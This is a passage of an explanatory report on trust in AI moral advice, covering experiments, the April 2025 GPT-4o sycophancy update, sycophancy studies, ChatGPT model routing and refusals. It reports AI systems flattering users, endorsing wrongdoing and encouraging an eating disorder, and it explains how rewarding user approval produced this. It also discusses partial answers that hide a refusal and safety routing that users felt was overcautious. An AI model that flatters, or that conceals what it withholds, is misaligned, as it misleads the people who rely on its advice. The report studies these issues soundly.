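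However, participants risk nothing by moving a slider, and changing a stated judgment is very different from changing behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither kind of advice changed people's behaviour when they had incentives at stake. Its participants' preference for AI advice also conflicts with the results of Myers and Everett, whose participants never talked to an adviser.

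### What military cadets wrote about a robot adviser

The cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* already knew their robot or human assistant well, so they had more than a label by which to judge its advice. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. These proportions are almost identical, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction.

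Cadets also explained their answers in writing, and there they did treat the robot differently. One wrote that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness", and that it saw only the end goal. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet thought the robot probably had decent information behind its suggestion but did not completely trust its moral reasoning, and another called it useful for intelligence but not for advice.

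None of the cadets with a human assistant questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot and another could not remember who he was.

Cadets complained that the robot saw only the end goal, even though the human assistant had given exactly the same advice. Those who disliked the recommendation could put it down to the robot being a machine, but when it came from the human they had to treat it as his opinion. Cadets also accepted that the robot had good information but doubted its morals, a distinction that matches the two kinds of trust Starr and colleagues measured.

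These remarks came from a minority. After the robot's first recommendation, only 8 of the 41 cadets mentioned trust or distrust in it. The rest mostly wrote about the number of dead, the innocence of civilians or the duties of soldiers. Doubts about machines don't seem to have made the robot any less influential, although they may have led a few cadets to resist its advice.

### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

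People may be less averse to AI advice when they can read it before choosing. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters and gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its style wouldn't reveal that an AI had written the answers. All the letters appeared after the model was released, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training.

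In a pilot in autumn 2023, 187 participants judged the answers without being told who had written them. They included members of the public, MBA students, and a panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. Participants who rated single answers found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who saw both side by side preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. The expert panel chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but this figure is rough because only 11 experts made these comparisons.

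The main experiment had 642 participants, each of whom considered five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The source they would rather have advice from | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with sources named | The answer more useful to the letter writer | 53.2% |
| Both answers, with sources hidden | The answer more useful to the letter writer | 46.3% |

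The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is weaker evidence that good advice overcomes aversion than it looks, because the question changed as well. People who had seen no advice chose between "a human expert" and "an AI such as ChatGPT", while people who had seen both answers judged which was more useful. Somebody could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still prefer to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may account for some of the drop.

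The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the question and the answers were the same. Naming the sources increased the share of choices for Appiah by about seven percentage points. Participants also rated his advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when the sources were named, but there was no clear difference when the sources were hidden.

Some of those seven points may reflect respect for an expert rather than aversion to an AI, since participants learned both facts at once. Comparing GPT-4 with a human who has no special qualifications would help separate the two effects.

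In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read GPT-4's answer chose it less often than others chose AI advice without reading it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Participants therefore seem to have paid attention to what the answers said, as well as who wrote them.

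According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed GPT-4's success to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training. If he is right, readers may have liked its answers partly because they were familiar. Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi for averaging people's moral views. Usefulness ratings can't be used to rebut that criticism, because they depend on the same people's views. The expert panel reduces this problem, but only slightly. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the results may understate how good current AI advice would seem.

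Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could show AI advice next to a human expert's and reveal the sources only after people have considered the arguments. They admit that this raises questions about manipulation. If the hospital did this without telling the nurse and she found out, the secrecy would give her a better reason for distrust than the AI label would have.

How an adviser sounds also affects trust. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which trust depended on how well an AI adviser's style suited the severity of the situation, not just on whether it seemed friendly or logical. Choosing a suitable tone shows some judgment, and a person who joked about a dying patient would deserve less trust. But developers can adjust an assistant's tone without improving its advice, so a suitable tone is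 weak evidence that the assistant is right.

### Whether the distrust is reasonable

People can rate a human and an AI differently for the same advice without being prejudiced if they are judging more than the advice. Myers and Everett asked participants how trustworthy the adviser was and whether they would trust it on other issues, and the source is relevant to both questions. The human was an expert with extensive training, while the AI was an unknown system. Neither gave more than a sentence of justification, so participants who rated them differently could have been making a sensible guess about what that sentence left out.

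The case that people are prejudiced against AI advice is stronger in the Ethicist experiment. Participants could read two full answers and judged which would be more useful to the letter writer. Who wrote an answer has little bearing on its usefulness, unless the reader plans to take the author's word for something. If some participants marked GPT-4 down just for being an AI, they were discounting reasons they could have judged for themselves.

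One defence of distrusting AI moral advice is that the AI bears no consequences for giving it. If the retired ward sister tells the nurse to report her friend and it goes badly, she will probably hear about it, and people who respect her may think less of her judgment, so she has a reason to be careful. The chatbot has no reputation on the ward and will not find out what happened. Its developer might suffer if the product gave terrible advice to thousands of people, but the company is unlikely to hear about a single lost friendship.

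This is a good reason for the nurse to be wary of advice she can't check. It is probably not the main reason for the distrust in these experiments, because the human advisers had little to lose either. The advisers in Myers and Everett's studies were fictional. Appiah has a reputation to protect, but he doesn't have to live with the effects of his advice on his correspondents' families. The cadets complained that a computer doesn't understand morality, not that nobody could hold it to account. Bigman and Gray's explanation was also about the mental capacities that machines lack.

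A direct test would vary the consequences of giving bad advice and keep the source the same. Some participants could read that the human adviser is anonymous and will never learn the outcome, and others that the AI's developer must pay compensation for bad advice. If trust depends on these consequences, participants should trust the anonymous human less and the AI more.

It is harder to say whether a lack of inner experience is a good reason for distrust. An adviser that has never had a friend might underestimate how bad it is to lose one. But that mistake should make the advice worse in ways readers can notice, and the clergy and ethicists in the pilot did not find GPT-4's answers less useful than Appiah's. The problem might still appear in cases less familiar than those in a newspaper column.

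Having nothing at stake can even make an adviser seem more trustworthy. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) distinguishes making moral decisions from checking that people follow existing moral rules. In one of its studies, the 302 participants were more favourable to AI in the compliance role. Of those who considered that role, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered moral decisions. A ward manager who wants to avoid a scandal has a motive to keep the nurse quiet, while a chatbot has no career to protect. But the company or hospital behind the chatbot may have its own interests, so participants may have been too quick to assume that an AI's advice would be impartial.

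The comparison also depends on which human gives the advice. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant people. The study covered trust in general, not moral advice, but the same ranking would be sensible for the nurse. She has good reason to prefer a mentor who knows the ward over a chatbot, but much less reason to prefer an anonymous commenter on a nursing forum.

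The nurse will have to answer for what she does, whichever adviser she chooses. In the experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants took a high degree of responsibility whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Myers and Everett's results suggest that other people would blame her more for following an AI than for following a human who gave the same advice. If she reports her friend and turns out to be wrong, people will probably accept "the ward sister agreed with me" more readily than "ChatGPT agreed with me". She could therefore have a practical reason to ask the ward sister even if she thinks the chatbot's advice is just as good.

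## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT ran on, which caused the chatbot to flatter people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation at the same time, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

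OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users soon posted replies in which the change was obvious. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and that ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating "the clean burn of hunger". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. The user described this as "manipulation" rather than "refinement".

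By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. (OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o itself, in a separate episode.) In its second account, OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

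The forum user was partly right to call this manipulation, since unearned praise exploits a common weakness. But nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anybody planned it. A user who thought the company was deliberately flattering people had noticed a real fault but was probably wrong about its cause.

### How rewarding approval produces agreement

Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and a set of reward signals is used to score them. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's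 replies.

Suppose the nurse writes that she would rather not report her colleague. A frank reply points out the risk to patients. A flattering reply tells her that her loyalty does her credit. The scores below are invented, and the totals show what happens when user ratings count for more:

| | Other signals | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
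| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Training makes frank replies more common under the first weighting and flattering ones more common under the second, although neither reply has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery. Over many thousands of prompts, the model learns whatever the higher-scoring replies have in common, such as taking the user's side.

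OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first account, OpenAI also says that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback. People can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, when they know how it made them feel but not how the advice turned out. The nurse might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up on Monday and regret following it in June, but the rating would still be positive.

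User ratings are probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that several changes had combined, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* mentions people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this began before the update. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer test, cites work in which models became sycophantic even when researchers had carefully filtered the training data. The ratings seem to have strengthened an existing tendency.

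### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, not ordinary requests for advice, such as a nurse's. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version.

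Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the figures over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. A better test would not depend on whether users are pleased. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a test that presents the same quarrel twice, once from each side. In 25% of 1,591 quarrels, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions told both narrators that they were not in the wrong. The figure rose to 63% when the researchers instructed the model to be strongly sycophantic.

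OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when user trials look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It also said that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and that people relied on ChatGPT for such advice much more than they had a year earlier.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

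The restored version of GPT-4o still agreed with people a great deal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers put the difference across all their tests at 49%, which also appears to be in percentage points.

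The rates count only responses that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, that was just 885 of the 3,027, so someone using these chatbots would have seen clear endorsement less often than the percentages suggest.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had decided that the narrator was in the wrong. The models sided with the narrator in 51% of them. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. Models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements describing harmful behaviour, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

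*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* points out that people on Reddit may be unusually quick to disagree. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared the models with paid crowdworkers, and the paper's own experiment also supports their finding. People discussed a donation in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the human ones. Hardly any adviser of either kind openly challenged the plan.

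Newer models have not solved the problem. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatbots give more arguments for the choice a user is leaning towards than against it. All 102 models they tested did so on average, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the tendency has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2024.

*Pander Score* (2026) reports more favorable results for some current models. It measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the view implied in the user's message. In ordinary conversation, scores for the leading models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Every model went along with doubtful claims much more readily when the prompt was worded as an instruction.

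Both results can be right, because a model may not change its answer about whether a claim is true and still give mostly arguments that suit the user. One-sided arguments matter more in moral advice. A chatbot could give the nurse the correct reporting rules and then offer her four reasons to stay silent and one to speak up.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in longer conversations, where a simulated user kept pressing for a preferred answer. The models tended to give in as the conversation went on. When told to put accuracy first, they often became cold and ignored the feelings the user had expressed. The researchers designed the 500 scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the test is weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use.

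### What a flattering reply does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (The 2025 preprint had two, with 1,604.) In the first two, people imagined being the narrator of a quarrel, whom most readers had blamed. They read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to be either sycophantic or disapproving. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

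The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic advice, in points on scales that run up to 7:

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI (801) | Own quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
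| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

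People trusted the sycophantic version of the adviser more, even though it made them less willing to put things right. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, people trusted the reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The same gap between trust and influence appeared in the experiments with moral dilemmas.

The main weakness of the comparison is that every adviser either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it, so people may have been marking down criticism more than rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral adviser because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

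*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral version of the AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. People who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic version felt more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more validated (by 0.73) than people who talked to the neutral one, but they did not rate its practical information any higher. This suggests that people like flattery for more than the absence of criticism, although these ratings measured support, not trust.

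Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 0.2 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who decided alone. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

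People seem to have learned something from the chatbot and allowed for some of its bias. But when the researchers made it more sycophantic, the two groups no longer moved closer together, so people could correct for its bias only up to a point. The result is reassuring about everyday decisions but less so about quarrels, because someone who has just fallen out with a friend has more need to feel blameless than someone deciding how to invest.

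### Trust in advice about a donation

The donation experiment was unusual because people's decisions involved real money. Its 572 participants were recruited through an online panel. Some served as advisers, while others decided how much, if any, of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a charity that fights malaria if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

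People rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers (5.68 against 4.81 out of 7) and also as more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35). These ratings can't show whether people noticed the flattery and didn't mind it, because the sycophancy score came from statements such as "The advisor reassured me that my initial plan was good." Someone can agree with that and believe that the plan really was good.

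Flattery probably also explains only a small part of the difference in trust. Among people who talked to the AI, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.22. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities, so they were easy to outdo.

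The more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought it was, so agreement seems to have made them less suspicious. This was equally true of humans and the AI (correlations of about −0.4). If this holds more widely, feeling manipulated will be a poor guide to sycophancy, because people will be least suspicious of the advisers that flatter them most.

Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out that talking to the AI reduced donations by as much as £10. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the people it was talking to, and when it named an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers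 did.

### When the flattery is hard to miss

The reaction to the April update suggests that flattery raises trust when it is mild or unnoticed, but destroys trust once it becomes blatant or someone exposes it. Good evidence supports the first claim, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

The best evidence that flattery can lower trust comes from *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), in which 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either shifted to agree with the person or stayed balanced, and its tone was either full of praise or neutral. Agreeing made it seem more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 against 3.71 out of 7), but less authentic when it also praised the person (3.55 against 4.03), and this lowered trust. One participant compared the chatbot to a "yes man", who is hard to take seriously because he always agrees.

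These effects were small, and praise also raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a social companion. People rated the chatbot that was full of praise as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81), so the experiment may not have tested blatant flattery.

Naveed and Fain tested a cruder kind of sycophancy by having 200 people discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The most sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy. In a separate test of factual questions, it gave the right answer only 9% of the time after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged it, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 82% for one instructed to be objective. But people did not trust it significantly less than the ordinary version. They trusted the objective version less, giving it an average of 3.73 out of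 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version.

The topics may have helped the sycophantic version, because people were giving opinions and had little chance to catch it in a mistake. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it expressed it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy made people think less of the chatbot, but the effect was far too small to suggest that it destroyed their trust. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

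People did not tire of flattery within a few weeks, either. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to talk to a chatbot every other day for three weeks or to a control group without one. People who used a sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used a neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

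### When somebody points out the flattery

A company or regulator could try to expose flattery by warning users about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

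The banner reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its competence by 0.11, and it made people a little less keen to use the chatbot again. It did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends, although the study could have missed a small benefit. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome.

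People who read the warning still felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the advice kept its influence. They may also have thought that the warning applied to other people. People can't tell from a general warning whether a particular reply is flattery, and someone who has just explained their side of a quarrel can easily believe that the chatbot agrees because they are right.

In April 2025 users had more specific evidence. They saw screenshots of absurd praise for other people, and they could compare the new version with the previous week's. This may explain why the reaction was so much stronger than anything in the experiments. But the people who posted complaints were not a random sample. OpenAI's accounts include no figures for trust before and after the update, and the users in its trial had liked the new version.

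A fairer test of exposure would show people what the chatbot says to the other side. Suppose the nurse learned that the same chatbot had told her colleague that skipping the checks was understandable and that a true friend would keep quiet. She would then know that its support depended on who was asking, which is a good reason to trust it less and one she could not get from a banner.

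## Unexplained refusals and model switches in ChatGPT

When ChatGPT refuses to answer or suddenly changes its manner, a sceptical user often has nothing to examine, whereas flattery is visible in the reply and can be questioned. From August 2025, OpenAI repeatedly changed which models people were talking to, sometimes mid-conversation. Users protested, largely because they could not tell what had changed or why.

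### How ChatGPT lost GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with no transition period, withdrew GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble that April. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Someone who had spent a week working through a dilemma with GPT-4o could return to find a different model continuing the discussion below GPT-4o's replies.

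Many users complained on Reddit, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also called the sudden removal a mistake and said that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

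OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement 15 days earlier, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that users could now adjust the warmth of newer models and that only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, since only paying users could choose the model, and 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users could still be several hundred thousand people.

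Some of them felt that OpenAI had broken a promise, according to TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*. The campaign to save the model was still going eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so the company would not have to keep running it.

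### How a router chooses a model

With GPT-5, ChatGPT also began choosing which model answers each message, a choice many users had made for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router, the software that picks between them. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on data such as which responses users prefer, when they switch models by hand, and whether answers are correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead.

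Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. If the nurse got a shallow answer, she couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was bad at ethical questions or the router had misclassified hers as easy. She might also suspect the company of using a cheaper model to save money. Platformer argued that people have little reason to trust AI companies to choose for them, because platforms will push them towards the cheapest option whenever they can. This doubt is about alignment, so a more accurate router would not remove it.

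In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router that automatically chose a model for users on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. Their questions then went to the fastest model by default, which made ChatGPT more predictable for them but no better at hard questions.

### Emotional messages and a hidden switch

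On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon also route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

On 27 September users discovered that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. According to his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the router works message by message, switches models only temporarily, and covers "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

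Suppose the nurse has selected GPT-4o. She asks where to find the reporting form, then writes that she feels sick about betraying a friend, then asks for help with an email. GPT-4o might answer the first and third messages while another model answers the second. If the second reply sounds guarded, she may conclude that she has said something wrong, or that OpenAI has changed GPT-4o. She could ask which model answered, but she wouldn't think to ask unless she suspected a switch.

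*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), by a pseudonymous user, gives the most detailed account of what triggered the router. Lex examined 48 exchanges, using technical data that identified the model behind each reply. The standard GPT-5 answered a plain request to condense its last reply. When Lex made the same request after praising the chatbot and calling it by a pet name, "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered, a model that OpenAI had not documented. Nothing in the message suggested distress. One aggrieved user's data can't show how often this happened, but The Decoder reports that others confirmed similar results.

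Paying customers objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and said adults should be free to choose a model that suited their own tolerance for risk. Users could not turn the routing off. Others felt patronised because an affectionate remark could get them treated as if they were in crisis. The switch also came just after they had written something personal, when a change of voice is most likely to feel like a rejection.

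OpenAI's case for the router begins with users who were harmed. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. OpenAI says reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. People who are losing touch with reality may well prefer a model that agrees with them, so a safeguard they could override by choosing a different model would fail those who most needed it. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the change.

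There is also some evidence that newer models handled these conversations better. On 3 October OpenAI updated its default model and began routing messages that showed distress to it instead of to the slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update, which drew on work with more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the figure doesn't show whether the September routing had helped anyone.

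None of this explains why ChatGPT didn't tell users about the switch. Turley promised that ChatGPT would answer truthfully when asked, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider the information dangerous. That weakens one possible defence, that a notice could upset someone in crisis by telling them software had flagged their message. A short, neutral label would have spared everyone else the guesswork. The users who accused OpenAI of complete secrecy went too far, since it had announced the plan 25 days earlier. They were right that the announcement had mentioned only acute distress, and that nothing in the conversation showed when the router had acted.

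Since May 2026, a cautious reply from ChatGPT can also depend on an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about past signs of serious risk. ChatGPT may use them later to calm a conversation down or withhold details. OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read the notes, so someone who gets a refusal may be unable to find its cause in the current conversation.

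### Update opacity

Update opacity is the inability to tell how or why an update changed a system's reasoning. It can persist even when the user knows which model is answering. In August 2025 anyone could read that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, but the nurse could not tell from the announcement whether GPT-5 would weigh loyalty against patient safety as GPT-4o had.

Release notes often describe changes in a model's style more than changes in its judgment. The entry for 10 February 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes responses that are "more measured and grounded in tone" and advice that puts the most important information first. Suppose that on 9 February ChatGPT had told the nurse to wait, and on 11 February it had told her to report her colleague at once. The update might have changed how ChatGPT weighed the risk to patients, or the answer might have differed by chance.

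The notes also record that on 10 January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, called Extended. It corrected the accidental change on 4 February. Users who felt that Extended answers had become shallower during those weeks may well have been right. Any who blamed cost-cutting were wrong about the cause, but they could not have learned that from the answers.

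People can also notice a real change but misdescribe it. Under the hashtag #keep4o, many users called GPT-4o's successors cold, robotic or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concludes that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users noticed some other change in the replies and experienced it as a loss of warmth.

### Attachment to a model and anger at its maker

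Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had a similar experience in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play. Thousands suffered mental distress, according to Ynetnews' *Users mourn as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, and many GPT-4o users later compared their loss with that episode. Earlier research on Replika, which Wu summarises, helps explain the reaction. People valued a companion that seemed accepting and did not judge them, and these relationships usually grew gradually. A company can change such a companion overnight without changing its name or appearance.

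Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the August 2025 protest over the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, but people protested collectively mainly because OpenAI had given them no choice about the switch. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Others had lost a tool they had carefully fitted to their work.

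These users mostly still trusted GPT-4o but had lost some of their trust in OpenAI. Trust in a model and trust in its company can easily move in opposite directions, because people who depend more on a model have more to fear from a company that can remove it. Their trust in GPT-4o may still have been misplaced. A user who misses being understood may partly miss being agreed with, and readers can't distinguish the two from a post about the loss.

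### Flat refusals, explained refusals and partial answers

Refusals don't require any change of model, and users meet them in every chatbot. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight replies each, 3,840 in total. Participants read a request, such as one for classic jokes, along with a reason for making it. The reason was either harmless (collecting jokes for a coffee-table book) or malicious (finding jokes to reuse offensively). They then saw one of five kinds of reply, all written in advance by GPT-4o:

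- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered information on a related, safer topic
- a partial answer, which was vague or incomplete but never admitted to withholding anything
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best, whatever the reason for the request. They rated flat refusals worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers lowered every positive rating by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explained refusals and offers of a safer topic ranked between partial answers and flat refusals, and explaining a refusal mostly improved how transparent the chatbot seemed.

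Participants also rated a partial answer that concealed a refusal as more transparent than a plain refusal. This is understandable, because they couldn't tell what the partial answer had left out, but it means that a company could raise its transparency ratings by concealing refusals.

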